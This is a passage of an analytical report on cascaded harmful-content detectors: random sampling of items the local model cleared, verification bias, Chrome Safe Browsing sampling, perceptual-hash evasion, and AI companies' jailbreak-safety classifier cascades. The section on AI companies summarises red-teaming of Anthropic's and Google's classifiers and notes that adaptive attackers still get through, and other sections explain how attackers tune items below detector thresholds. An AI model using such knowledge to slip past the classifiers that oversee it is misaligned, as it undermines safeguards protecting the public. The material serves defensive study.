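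So someone has to check which of the server's positives are correct. An operator who accepted them all and multiplied by 1,000 would conclude that the local model missed 99,000 harmful items a day, when it missed 100. Subtracting the expected false alarms doesn't solve this. There would be about 36,000 of them over a year, and chance alone would typically move that total by about 190, which is more than the 35 harmful items the sample would catch in that time.

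Even with perfect review, a single day's estimate is nearly useless. On 90% of days the sample contains no harmful items, so the estimate is zero. On most of the others it contains one, so the estimate is 1,000. These estimates average to the correct figure of 100, but only over many days. After a year, with about 35 confirmed misses, the operator could put the true figure between roughly 67 and 133 a day.

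The *rule of three* covers the common case in which reviewers find nothing. If a random sample of n items contains no harmful ones, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share is about 3 ÷ n. It comes from asking how large a share p could be and still leave a 5% chance of an empty sample:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For one day's sample of 9,899 items, the limit is 0.03%, or about 3,000 of the 9.9 million items cleared that day. If the local model had missed 3,000 harmful items and flagged 900, its sensitivity would be 23%. The operator therefore needs a month or more of clean daily samples to rule out a very bad detector. Thirty days in a row with no harmful items in the sample would lower the limit to 100 misses a day.

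Sampling is much better at detecting a large change. Suppose attackers adapt half of the harmful items, so that the local model misses 550 a day instead of 100. Over 30 days, reviewers checking the server's positives should confirm about 16 misses, up from 3. An operator who investigated whenever the monthly count reached 8 would investigate needlessly in about 1% of ordinary months and overlook the change in about 1% of months with the change. Without the sample, the only sign would be an ambiguous fall in confirmed flags.

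That calculation assumes that the server recognises evading pages as well as any others. If it did no better than the second detector in Lei and colleagues' experiment, which caught 6 of the 32 pages made from scores alone, the monthly count would rise from 3 to about 4, a difference that chance could easily produce. Reviewing only the server's positives reintroduces verification bias at the server stage, since nobody examines what the server cleared. To measure misses that both models share, reviewers would have to examine a sample of items that neither model flagged. This takes a lot of reviewer time because almost all of those items are harmless.

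The sample can also supply training examples, though slowly. Miao and colleagues successfully retrained Chrome's visual model on 50 altered pages. With 500 evading items a day and a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, devices would send one every two days, so collecting 50 would take about 100 days even if reviewers recognised every one.

### Campaigns and single items

When many people open the same phishing page, each opening is a separate item with its own chance of selection. If q is the sampling rate and k is the number of copies or openings, then

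chance that the server receives at least one = 1 − (1 − q)^k

At a sampling rate q of 1 in 1,000, a page that one person opens has a 0.1% chance of reaching the server. The chance is 9.5% for 100 openings, 63% for 1,000, and 95% for 2,995. That last number is close to 3 ÷ q, and the 3 is the same as in the rule of three because both formulas set the chance of an empty sample at 1 in 20.

| Sampling rate | Extra checks a day | Ordinary misses in the sample, of 100 | Server false alarms a day | Openings for a 95% chance of selection |
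|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 98,991 | 1 | 990 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,899 | 0.1 | 99 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 990 | 0.01 | 10 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | about 3 million |

Sampling 1 in 100 cleared items would nearly double the server's work and still find only one of the day's 100 ordinary misses. Giving a single targeted page an even chance of reaching the server would require uploading half of all cleared items. Sampling is therefore very unlikely to catch an attack written for one person or an image that two people exchange privately.

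The server must also recognise the page once it receives a copy. If its model fails on one copy of an unchanging page, it will probably fail on all of them. In that case, extra openings raise the chance that the server receives the page, but not the chance that it recognises it. Unless a person examines the sample, a model that recognises 19% of evading pages will expose at most 19% of such campaigns, however large they are.

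Random sampling also causes a delay. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a page is first selected, on average, at its thousandth opening, and most of the earlier visitors have had no protection. A phishing page that lasts only minutes may be gone before a reviewer looks at the report. For such pages, the sample is more useful for learning how the attacker gets past the local model than for blocking that address.

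A phisher can also divide his 3,000 openings among 100 addresses. The server should then receive about three of them, each from a different address, and blocking those three addresses leaves 97 working. The sample still helps if the provider can recognise that all 100 pages came from the same kit, because k is then the number of openings across the whole family. An attacker who knows the sampling rate and wants to keep his risk below 10% has to stop after 105 openings per recognisable family. This limits mass phishing but hardly affects an attacker targeting one company's finance director.

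### Sampling suspicious items more often

Most cleared items score near zero, while ordinary misses probably tend to score closer to the threshold. A provider could therefore sample higher-scoring items more heavily. Suppose the top 1% of cleared items by score, about 99,000 a day, contain 60 of the 100 ordinary misses. (Only a sample could reveal the real distribution.) The provider still makes 9,899 checks, half on this group and half on the other cleared items.

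It then samples 1 in 20 of the high-scoring items and finds 3 misses a day. It samples only 1 in 1,980 of the remaining 9.8 million items and finds 0.02 misses a day. Together, the two samples find about 30 times as many misses as uniform sampling does for the same money. Inverse-probability weighting keeps the estimate unbiased by counting each high-scoring miss as 20 and each low-scoring miss as 1,980. Sampling every item just below the threshold would amount to lowering the threshold.

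An attacker who holds the local weights can exploit the uneven sampling rates. He already tests drafts until the model clears them, and he can continue until the score falls into the range that devices sample least. If the device makes the random choice, its software has to contain the rates, so he can read those too. In the example, his page now has to be opened about 5,900 times before its chance of selection reaches 95%, twice as many times as before. If the provider had taken all its samples from the high scores, it would have found 6 ordinary misses a day but would never have received his page.

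With a fixed budget, the average sampling rate over all cleared items stays at 1 in 1,000, so raising the rate for some scores means lowering it for others. The lowest rate is therefore highest when every item has the same chance of being sampled. This makes uniform sampling the best guarantee against an attacker who can reach any score, though not every attacker can. The fake bank page that Liang and colleagues altered still scored 0.28, and pushing a score lower may take changes that visitors would notice.

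A reasonable compromise is to sample all items at a uniform minimum rate and use the remaining samples where ordinary misses are likely. The provider can also base the extra sampling on features that cost money to fake. For example, it can sample newly registered web addresses more often, since a phisher who wants an old address has to buy one or break into somebody else's site.

### Programmes that examine their negatives

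Checking a random sample of negatives is routine in some other fields. ATHENA, an American trial of cervical screening, enrolled 47,208 women in 2008 and 2009. The researchers tested them for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancer, and examined their cervical cells under a microscope. Among women aged 25 and over, they referred those with abnormal cells or a positive HPV result for colposcopy, a close examination of the cervix. They also referred a random sample of women who had tested negative. Neither the women nor the examining doctors knew the test results until after the examination, so the doctors couldn't search harder in women who had tested positive.

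Castle, Stoler and colleagues reported the first results in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2011. The examinations found severe precancerous changes or cancer in 274 women, 252 of whom had tested positive on the trial's main HPV test. That gives a sensitivity of 92%, but only among women who had the examination. About 35,000 women tested negative on both that HPV test and cytology, and most of them never had the examination.

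Even a low rate of disease in a group that size changes the result a lot. Wright, Stoler and colleagues (2015), in *Primary cervical cancer screening with human papillomavirus*, put the three-year rate among women negative on both tests at 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1% to 0.6%. Applied to 35,000 women, that interval runs from 35 cases to 210, and the HPV test's sensitivity would then be between 84% and 53%. This calculation is rough, and it overstates the misses because some of the disease developed after the first tests. It still shows why the researchers examined healthy-looking women, since they couldn't have corrected the 92% without them. The remaining uncertainty comes mostly from how few of the negatives had disease.

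Lawyers face the same problem when they use software to screen documents. In a large American lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of emails for relevant ones to hand over, and software discards most of the emails before a person reads any. An *elusion test* measures the share of relevant documents in a random sample of those discarded. In January 2018 the federal court handling *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, a price-fixing case against poultry producers, ordered such a check. The validation sample contained 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 they had marked irrelevant, and up to 2,000 that the software had excluded from review. An expert then judged them all without knowing which group each came from.

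It matters that the expert doesn't know the earlier results, for the same reason as in ATHENA. A reviewer who knows that two earlier checks passed a web page will tend to pass it too. A provider that samples cleared items should mix them with flagged ones before review.

A poor search can still have low elusion. Suppose a company discards 990,000 documents, 1% of them relevant, and hands over 10,000 relevant ones. It has missed 9,900 relevant documents, almost half of the total. The hypothetical service's elusion is far lower, about 0.001%, although its local model misses a tenth of all harmful items. A sample of 2,000 cleared items would almost certainly contain none of the harmful ones. Legal review can use samples of that size because relevant documents are much more common than phishing pages.

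Social media companies sample at a scale closer to that of an on-device detector. Facebook randomly samples views of posts, has reviewers judge the posts, and calculates the *prevalence* of each kind of violation as a share of views. In its enforcement report for the third quarter of 2020, the company estimated that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views were of hate speech. It also reported a "proactive rate" of about 95%, meaning that it had found about 95% of the hate speech it acted on before any user reported it. Because that rate leaves out posts that nobody caught, Facebook could miss most of the hate speech on its site and still report 95%, so it also needs the prevalence figure.

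YouTube publishes a similar measure, the violative view rate. In April 2021, it announced that 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views in the last quarter of 2020 were of videos that broke its rules.

Facebook's sample contains too few examples of the rarest kinds of content to support an estimate, so in 2020 the company gave only an upper limit for terrorist material, 0.05% of views. By the rule of three, a sample of 6,000 views with no terrorist material would justify that limit. In the worked example, only 0.01% of items are harmful, so a sample of that size would probably not include any harmful item, let alone one of the tenth that the local model misses.

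Both companies can do this because the posts and videos are already on their servers. A reviewer who looks at a public post that the software cleared learns nothing its author was keeping private. With an on-device detector, the provider first has to take each sampled item from somebody's phone or computer.

### Chromium's sampled reports

Chrome already takes a very small random sample of this kind. The switch that controls it is on by default in Chromium. According to Chromium's description of the switch, Chrome sends a sample report when an address matches the allowlist for phishing detection, one of the lists of known-safe sites that Chrome normally doesn't score. Sampling those sites tests the list, since criminals sometimes break into trusted sites.

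A comment in Chromium's code explains the rate. Other Safe Browsing protections sample 1 in 100, but pages match this allowlist 1,000 times as often as the local model's verdict leads to a report, so the developers chose 1 in 100,000. The number below the comment is 0.000001, or 1 in a million, and Chrome uses that number, so it samples a tenth as often as the comment states. The mismatch was already there in July 2025 and was still there in June 2026. Either the comment or the number is presumably a mistake, but the code doesn't show which.

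The sample also includes pages outside its stated purpose. Under enhanced protection, Chrome makes the random draw for ordinary page-load scans whether or not the page is on the allowlist, and it reports a selected page even when the local models clear it. The server can therefore receive an unlisted phishing page that evaded the models, which could not happen under strict server confirmation. This may be a side effect, since neither the comment nor the description of the switch mentions it. In the Chromium code of July 2025, Chrome handles the server's reply to a sampled report like any other, so the visitor would get a warning if the server recognised the page as phishing.

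Several kinds of page drop out before Chrome sends the report:

- A page whose features Chrome fails to extract produces no sampled report. The phisher who fills a page with a huge number of elements to stop the scan escapes the sample as well.
- Once a browser has used up its daily allowance of reports, which the list of switches sets at 10 by default for enhanced protection, it sends no samples either.
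- Chrome checks a further "high-confidence" allowlist after the draw. In the June 2026 code it drops 99.99% of page loads that match this list, including selected ones. A page on both lists has about a 1 in 10 billion chance of reaching the server through the sample. In July 2025 the share was 95%, which made the chance about 1 in 20 million.

The precision of Google's estimate of the local model's misses depends on the number of sampled items, so a very large service can use a tiny sampling rate. If browsers with enhanced protection scanned 10 billion pages a day, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would send about 10,000 sampled reports. The hypothetical service gets the same number from 10 million items at 1 in 1,000, and both samples would measure the misses equally well.

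Exposing a campaign, by contrast, depends on the sampling rate itself. At a rate of 1 in a million, a phishing page would have to be opened about 3 million times in browsers with enhanced protection to have a 95% chance of being sampled. At the rate of 1 in 100,000 given in the comment, it would have to be opened about 300,000 times. Few phishing pages can get that many visitors before somebody reports them. Google may learn from Chrome's sample how often the local models and allowlists fail, but the sample offers almost no protection against any particular page.

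Another Chrome feature samples far more heavily. Under enhanced protection, Chrome checks page addresses with Google in real time. By default, it repeats 5% of these lookups in the background using the more private method designed for standard protection, which sends only an obfuscated part of the address. The developers wanted to find addresses that the first lookup marked safe but the second marked unsafe. They call these "false positives", but in this report a dangerous page that passes a check is a false negative.

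That rate is 50,000 times the rate for sampled phishing reports. Privacy probably explains much of the difference. The first lookup has already sent Google the address, so the second reveals little more, whereas a sampled phishing report describes a page that Chrome might otherwise have sent Google no information about. But the lookups compare one list with another, so they can't find a phishing page that is on neither.

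Developers have also used sampling instead of checking everything. Chromium's *Set PDF to SAMPLED_PING* records a decision to contact Safe Browsing about only a small fraction of PDF downloads. PDFs made up a huge share of the traffic and produced very few warnings, and each check delayed the user's download. The developers kept the sample because it "preserves some visibility" in case they needed to reverse the decision. This is a sensible use of sampling because the sample would show the increase if criminals started using PDFs in large numbers, though most of the early victims would have downloaded their files unchecked.

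Sampling coverage varies across the software. Chromium's *Create an experiment to send Protego sampled reports* added a trial of sampled reports for domains on another allowlist, used by a feature called Protego. On Android, Chromium's *[MaliciousApkDownloadCheck] Specify sampled ping behavior* turned off sampling for both allowlisted downloads and unsupported file types. The developers explained that the Android download check didn't yet use an allowlist, so it had no allowlisted downloads to sample.

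### Privacy and suppressed samples

Users can understand why a flagged item is sent to the server, because something about it looked suspicious. That justification doesn't apply to a random sample of cleared items, practically all of which are somebody's innocent browsing, messages or photos.

If a person opens 100 pages a day, sampling 1 in 1,000 would send about 36 of their pages to the provider each year. At Chrome's rate of 1 in a million, about one such person in 28 would have a page sampled in a year. The provider can reduce the harm by collecting features instead of the page, removing the user's identity and deleting the sample after review. But reviewers need enough detail to judge the item, so removing detail makes the estimate less reliable.

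Randomly sampling cleared pages from users with standard protection would break Google's promise that this setting sends extra data only when there is evidence of an incident, which may be why Chrome samples only users with enhanced protection. Those users have chosen a setting that sends Google the addresses they visit and a small sample of page content, and they can change it. Their choice makes the sampling easier to defend, but the results describe only people who made it. If they encounter different phishing pages from standard users, inverse-probability weighting won't correct the difference, because standard users' pages have no chance of being selected.

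Sampling is much more invasive when it involves private photos or encrypted messages. A provider that uploaded one photo in 1,000 for review would be showing strangers the family pictures of people it had no reason to suspect. It would also have to abandon any promise like Apple's that it learns nothing about photos that don't match. End-to-end encryption exists to prevent this kind of access, and a low sampling rate doesn't protect the people whose messages the device selects. It's hard to imagine a provider defending such a sample, so it will probably remain impossible to measure how many illegal images the detectors miss.

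Sampling would also be least reliable for these detectors, because someone hiding illegal images on his own phone can alter the software so that it never sends them. The server might notice if a phone stopped sending samples. At a sampling rate of 1 in 1,000, a phone that clears 100 items a day has only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of sending none in 90 days. At 1 in a million, the chance is 99%, so a lack of samples would not suggest tampering. Even at the higher rate, the owner could have the phone submit harmless photos at the expected frequency.

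The resulting estimate would cover only phones that run the scanner as its makers intended. If another 300 harmful images a day passed through altered phones, the sample in the worked example would still give an estimate of 100 misses, and a larger sample would only make the operator more confident in that wrong estimate.

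## Lowering the local threshold so that the server sees more

At any fixed local threshold, server confirmation can only add misses. But because the server removes most of the false alarms, an operator can set the threshold lower than if the local model worked alone. The local model then flags more items, and the two together may miss fewer than the local model would alone.

### Comparing systems with equally many false alarms

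In the hypothetical service, the local model alone catches 900 harmful items a day and the two-stage system catches 855. These counts make the local model look better than it is, because it also produces 99,990 false positives a day, about a hundred times as many as the two-stage system.

A fairer comparison holds both systems to the same final false positive rate. The two-stage system produces about 1,000 false positives a day, or 1 in 10,000 harmless items. To match that rate by itself, the local model would need a much higher threshold, and would then catch fewer harmful items. If it caught 600 a day, the two-stage system would catch 255 more with the same number of false positives. The actual difference would depend on how well the local model's scores separate harmful items from harmless ones.

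If the lone model could catch more than 855 at that rate, it would beat the two-stage system at these settings. But an operator who can choose both thresholds never has to do worse than the lone model. The operator could keep the local threshold high and set the server's threshold low enough to confirm every flag, which would give the same results as the lone model.

The server can still confirm only what the local model flags, but server confirmation lets the operator choose a lower threshold, at which the local model flags 900 harmful items instead of 600.

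### What a lower threshold costs

Suppose the operator lowers the local threshold, which raises the local model's sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.98 and its false positive rate from 0.01 to 0.05. The local model then flags 980 harmful items and 499,950 harmless ones. If the server performs as before, it confirms 931 of the harmful items and about 5,000 of the harmless ones.

| Arrangement | Items escalated | Harmful items caught | Harmful items missed | False positives |
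|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local model alone, high threshold (assumed) | 0 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Server confirmation, original threshold | 100,890 | 855 | 145 | 1,000 |
| Server confirmation, lower threshold | 500,930 | 931 | 69 | 5,000 |
| Everything escalated | 10,000,000 | 950 | 50 | 99,990 |

The lower threshold cuts misses by more than half, but each extra catch requires far more server checks. At the original threshold, the server checks about 118 items for every harmful one it confirms. The next 76 catches require another 400,000 checks, or about 5,300 each. Catching the last 19 requires escalating every item, which adds 9.5 million checks, or half a million each.

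The lower local threshold also produces five times as many final false positives, so the second and third rows aren't directly comparable. To get back to 1,000, the operator would have to make the server strict enough to wrongly confirm only 0.2% of the harmless items it receives. A stricter server also rejects more correct flags. The lower local threshold still catches more harmful items if the stricter server confirms at least 87.3% of the 980 it receives, which is just over 855.

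The figure of 931 may also be too high. The local model scored the 80 extra harmful items as less suspicious, and they may also be harder for the server to recognise. If the server confirmed only half of them, the system would catch 895.

If a user opens 100 harmless pages a day, the browser would send about five of them to the server, up from one. Random sampling at 1 in 1,000 would send only about 36 a year. With Chrome's default limit of three reports a day, the browser would on average stop checking pages after 60 harmless ones instead of 300, which would cancel some of the gain in sensitivity.

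When the device escalates everything, the local model filters out nothing, and all 99,990 of the server's own false positives reach users. To remove them, the operator would have to raise the server's threshold or use the local model's score as a second piece of evidence about each item.

### Cascades with a permissive first stage

Some working systems set the first threshold low on purpose, as Viola and Jones did in their face detector. The iPhone's "Hey Siri" detector works much like server confirmation. Apple's article about early versions describes a very small neural network that runs all day on a low-power processor. If that network's score passes a threshold, the main processor wakes up and checks the sound with a larger network. The phone then compares the voice with its owner's, and finally Apple's server checks the first words. If the server finds something else, such as "Hey Seriously",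 it signals the phone to go back to sleep.

The larger network has two thresholds of its own. A score above the upper one activates Siri. A score between the two doesn't, but it makes the phone more sensitive for a few seconds, so that Siri responds if the person repeats the phrase, even if no more clearly. The phone stays in this state so briefly that false activations hardly increase.

This works because the speaker wants the phone to respond and will try again if it doesn't, but a phisher whose page narrowly passes a detector has no reason to have the page checked again.

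Apple had the same trouble measuring misses as the operator of a phishing detector. It estimated false activations every week from production data, but the system didn't record attempts that failed to trigger it. To estimate these misses, Apple used recordings made for the purpose, the share of genuine requests among scores just above the threshold, and samples of scores just below it from phones its developers carried. The article plots the trade-off between the two errors for two early models, but gives no miss rate for the finished system.

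In a later article, from the time of iOS 17, Apple called the first stage a "high-recall" detector (*recall* is another word for sensitivity) and the second a "high-precision" checker. On recent devices every stage runs locally, including several further checks for false activations. Apple again gave no recall figure for either stage.

TikTok screens videos with a cascade on a much larger scale. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage, the router, that uses little computation to compare each new video with a bank of known high-risk ones. The router discards 97.5% of the traffic. A large model that can interpret video and text examines the remaining 2.5%, so the whole system uses 1.5% of the computation needed to run that model on everything.

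In live tests on 12 kinds of violation, the system acted on 41% more videos on average and its precision improved, so it must have caught more real violations. The comparison was presumably with TikTok's existing moderation. A better second stage can therefore catch more violations as well as remove false alarms, if the first stage passes on enough of the real violations.

The study doesn't show how much the router misses. Wang and colleagues wrote that it maintains high recall, but gave no number. They drew their 50,000 test videos from the router's output, so a harmful video that the router discarded could not appear in the test. This is another case of verification bias. They acknowledged that the router leaves "a risk of missed detection". TikTok could measure that risk by reviewing a random sample of the discarded videos.

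### Safety classifiers at AI companies

AI companies use similar cascades to stop people from getting dangerous help from chatbots. They worry most about *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into giving answers it should refuse. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the system Anthropic built to protect its Claude models against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They argue for a low first threshold. The first stage escalates a suspicious exchange instead of refusing it, so it can flag a larger share of traffic without annoying many users, and a weaker model that costs less to run is good enough.

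In the first two-stage version, the first stage's threshold was lowered until it flagged the "vast majority" of attack examples from internal testing. About 10% of traffic then went to the second stage, but the system refused only 0.036% of production queries. An earlier system that ran one larger classifier on everything refused 0.038%, so the two had nearly the same false-alarm rate, assuming that most refusals were of harmless queries.

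Anthropic paid outsiders to attack both systems. They found 5 serious weaknesses in 569,000 queries to the cascade and 2 in 226,000 queries to the single classifier, which are almost identical rates. Discarding 90% of the traffic after a check that takes little compute therefore did no visible harm, but with counts this small, a substantial difference could easily have gone unnoticed. The cascade also used newer models, and the attackers faced different questions and rewards, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the first stage.

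A second experiment comes closer to the equal-false-alarm comparison. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the first stage with a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier that uses the chatbot model's internal activity as input. They set every system to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations and tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. Averaging the scores of the probe and a larger classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. A cascade that called the larger classifier only when the probe flagged an exchange also did better than the larger classifier alone, with about a hundredth of the computation.

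Part of that gain comes from the averaging. Under strict server confirmation, a local score has no further effect once it passes the threshold, whereas in Anthropic's version a very high probe score can outweigh some doubt in the second stage. The probe and the larger classifier also made less similar mistakes than two ordinary classifiers did, so each added information that the other lacked.

Anthropic tried a version on production traffic in December 2025. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic and the system refused 0.05%, or about one escalated exchange in 110. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious weakness. Cunningham and colleagues didn't publish the share of harmful exchanges that each stage misses, so it isn't clear which stage the successful attack got past.

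*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its probe has two thresholds. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to decide. The cascade consulted Flash on about 8% of prompts and made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide.

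The lower threshold matters most for misses, because Flash never receives a harmful prompt that scores below it. Kramár and colleagues reported miss rates for each classifier used alone, but not for the cascade's first stage. The probe they selected, used alone, missed 9% of short attack prompts, 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and 42% of prompts that another AI model had disguised. Flash alone missed 9%, 14% and 21%, respectively. The probe should miss fewer prompts as a first stage, because the cascade also escalates prompts that the probe scores as only slightly suspicious.

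Results from Kramár and colleagues also suggest that the best model to use alone may not be the best first stage. They ranked 16 classifiers by a score that counted a wrong flag on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss. The probe that ranked second from last missed only 3% of the multi-turn attacks and 4% of the disguised prompts. It ranked so low mainly because it wrongly flagged 44% of very long ordinary prompts. A second stage could correct those flags, but it would have to run many more checks. Kramár and colleagues didn't test the probe as a first stage.

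OpenAI uses a different kind of permissive first stage. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, reports that a fast classifier for GPT-5's reasoning models picks out content by topic, and a second model then decides whether the user may see the response. In a statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI says the first classifier determines only whether the content relates to biology. That is easier to judge than whether the content is dangerous, so the first stage should miss less. An attacker has to disguise the whole subject of the conversation to avoid the second stage.

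Apple's voice trigger is the only one of these systems whose first stage runs on the user's device, where someone could extract it. On recent devices, the later stages could be extracted too. But an attacker would gain little by speaking to a phone in a way that keeps it from responding. They would more likely want to activate somebody else's phone, which requires a false positive that gets past every stage.

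The first stages at TikTok, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run on the companies' own machines. People have strong reasons to evade them, but can only do so through queries the company can record. These systems therefore support the case for a low first threshold when the attacker can't test in private. Even then, a low threshold isn't a complete defence. Kramár and colleagues wrote that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector.

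### Testing against the new threshold

Lowering the threshold of an exposed local model recovers only the harmful items that score between the old threshold and the new one. If the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.5, the model now flags a phishing page that scores 0.79 but still misses one that scores 0.28, like the bank page that Liang and colleagues altered.

Lowering the threshold could help the operator on the first day, because an attacker who stops editing as soon as a draft passes will have many pages just below the old threshold. If 300 of the day's 500 evading items scored between 0.5 and 0.8, the server would receive all 300. It would confirm 285 of them if it recognised them as reliably as it does other harmful items.

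But every device needs the new threshold, so the attacker can read it, test his drafts again and release only those that score below 0.5. The lower threshold then helps only with the 500 items that nobody adapted. The system catches 38 more items a day (466 instead of 428), while the server still has to check about 400,000 more harmless ones.

The lower threshold may also make evasion harder, since the attacker has to change an item more to get its score below the threshold. This protects users if the extra changes make the item less effective, for instance by making a fake bank page less convincing. In principle, the operator could lower the threshold until no working attack scores below it.

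*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025), a study of multi-stage safety filters, illustrates how quickly this increases computation. Its filter escalates items whose scores lie within a chosen margin of a threshold. With a threshold of 0.15 and a margin of 0.05, it escalates only borderline cases, those scoring from 0.10 to 0.20. With a margin of 0.15, it escalates everything from 0 to 0.30. Harmful items with low scores then reach the second stage, but so do most harmless items, and that stage takes up most of the running time.

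### Image matching at three settings

*Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) tests whether a looser local check can stop evasion of perceptual hashing before it flags nearly everything. A hash-based scanner flags a photo if its hash is within a set distance of any hash in the database. Increasing that distance makes the scanner flag more photos, just as lowering a score threshold would.

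Jain and colleagues tested five hashing algorithms, including Facebook's PDQ, on about 1.2 million ordinary photos from ImageNet, a standard research dataset. In each of ten runs, 100,000 of these photos stood in for the illegal images in the database and 500,000 others for innocent photos. The team then altered 1,000 of the database images so that their hashes no longer matched the originals', and repeated this at three settings, from strict to loose. The simulated attacker could obtain the hash of any image, as the owner of a phone with an on-device scanner could, but didn't need to know how the algorithm worked.

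More than 99.9% of the images evaded detection. With four of the algorithms, all 10,000 did. With the fifth, a single image in one run could not be altered successfully. Loosening the match therefore had almost no effect on the success rate, but it had an enormous effect on innocent photos. Jain and colleagues estimated how many photos a scanner would wrongly flag each day on WhatsApp, whose users shared about 4.5 billion images a day in 2017:

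| Algorithm | Strictest setting | Middle setting | Loosest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 1 million | 130 million | 1.6 billion |
| pHash | 2 million | 104 million | 3.3 billion |
| pHash, continuous version | 18 million | 179 million | 660 million |
| dHash | 3 million | 106 million | 796 million |
| aHash | 175 million | 496 million | 1.1 billion |

For PDQ, loosening the threshold raises the share of innocent photos flagged from about 0.02% to 3% and then to 36%. The increase from 3% to 36% comes from allowing only five more of the hash's 256 bits to differ, 90 instead of 85.

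A server with the hypothetical false positive rate of 1% could reject most of these flags, leaving about 1.3 million final false positives a day at PDQ's middle setting. But to do so, it would have to examine almost 130 million innocent photos a day from a service that promises end-to-end encryption.

The looser thresholds forced the attacker to change the images more. Even at the loosest threshold, a change that Jain and colleagues considered imperceptible was enough to evade detection for 73% of the images with PDQ and 95% with dHash. The remaining images needed larger changes, which some viewers might notice, but a slight loss of quality is unlikely to matter much to someone hiding or trading illegal images.

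The team also considered strengthening the scanner by adding altered images to the database. This would not help much, because the attack can produce many versions of one image. When they made 50 versions of each of 100 images, the hashes of the versions differed from each other by roughly the matching distance, so a scanner with one version in its database would often miss another.

Waiting for several matches before acting on an account, as Apple planned to do, didn't solve the problem either. Jain and colleagues compared a person who shares 1,000 innocent photos with one who shares 900 innocent photos and 100 altered illegal ones. In their model, the two were about equally likely to reach any given number of matches. Longer hashes might reduce wrong flags and so make looser matching practical, but they left this for further work and warned that longer hashes also reveal more about each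 photo.

The estimates of wrong flags are rough because ImageNet photos may differ from the photos people send on WhatsApp. The estimates also leave out stricter settings. After reviewers pointed out duplicate photos in the collection, the team removed the duplicates and found that the strictest setting in its original study produced almost no wrong flags. The team dropped that setting as unrealistic for detecting illegal content. A provider might disagree and choose it to protect privacy, but an even stricter match would be easier to evade.

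### When a larger database catches altered images

Loose matching seemed to work when Jain and colleagues enlarged the database to 500,000 images and used the loosest setting, because the altered images the scanner caught happened to match database images other than their originals. Only 23.4% of altered images evaded PDQ and 3.4% evaded pHash.

Innocent photos can match in the same way. With the smaller database, PDQ's loosest setting already flagged 36% of them. At the strictest setting, a database five times as large produced about five times as many wrong flags, as expected if each added image has its own chance of an accidental match. If the same holds at the loosest setting, PDQ would flag nearly 90% of innocent photos with the larger database. The true figure may be lower, since similar photos tend to match the same images, but the scanner would still escalate nearly everything.

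Jain and colleagues noted, in their comparison of the two people, that the scanner flagged an altered illegal image about as often as an innocent photo. A flag therefore gives almost no information about whether a photo is an altered illegal image, and for these images the local check works like random sampling at a very high rate. A provider willing to upload 36% of everyone's photos could do about as well by keeping the strict setting, which still catches unaltered copies, and choosing the rest of that 36% at random.

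## Ways for an item to reach the server without a local flag

Lowering the threshold still leaves the decision to the local model, and a random sample reaches only a small share of what the model clears. A provider can also open a route to the server that doesn't depend on the local score. A harmful item then escapes only if every route misses it, or if the server receives it and wrongly clears it. The system can miss fewer harmful items than the local model alone, but the server also receives more harmless ones, which adds false positives and exposes more private data to it.

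### What a second route adds

Let L be the share of harmful items that the local model flags, and let r be the share that another route brings to the server. If the two are independent, then

share of harmful items that reaches the server = 1 − (1 − L) × (1 − r)

Each additional independent route adds another factor like (1 − r) to the product. The final sensitivity is this share times s2, the fraction of harmful items the server confirms among those it receives.

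Suppose a second route in the hypothetical service sends the server 30% of harmful items and 2% of harmless ones, whether or not the local model flags them. The server's error rates stay the same.

| Share that evades the local model (a) | Caught through local flags only | Caught with the second route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 855 | 884 |
| 0.5 | 428 | 584 |
| 1 | 0 | 285 |

When half the harmful items evade the local model, the system now catches 584, while even a perfect server relying only on local flags would catch 450. But the server also receives about 198,000 harmless items a day that the local model had cleared. This nearly triples its work and raises false positives from about 1,000 to about 2,980.

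The 30% must apply to items that the local model clears, since the server already receives the others. If the second route sent only 10% of the evading items to the server, the system would catch 489 instead of 584. A route is therefore most useful if the changes that fool the local model don't help an item avoid that route.

### Known-safe lists

Under server confirmation, a device by default sends the server only items it flags as suspicious. A device that stores a list of known-safe sites can instead send the server everything not on the list.

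Suppose the list covers 95% of harmless visits, and 2% of phishing pages are on listed sites. The device then escalates 5% of harmless items and 98% of harmful ones, the same rates as with the lower local threshold considered earlier, and the server again catches 931 harmful items a day. When half the harmful items evade the local model, the server catches only 466 with the lower threshold. With the list, it still catches 931 if it recognises the altered pages, because editing a page doesn't change whether its address is on the list.

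Chrome applies this idea to addresses by default. According to Google, the browser first looks for an address on a stored list of safe sites and, if it isn't there, sends an obfuscated part of it to Google. Chrome previously compared addresses with a stored list of unsafe sites, which it updated every 30 to 60 minutes (Google, 2024). Many short-lived sites were gone before the next update. According to MacRumors' *Google Chrome Gains Real-Time URL Protection on Mac and iOS* (2024), Google forecast at launch that the change would block 25% more phishing attempts.

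This default check achieves much less than the calculation suggests. The server receives part of an address but no page content, so it can recognise only sites that Safe Browsing has already confirmed as unsafe. Under enhanced protection, Chrome also sends full addresses and some page content when it has no information about a site, so Google can judge pages it has not seen before.

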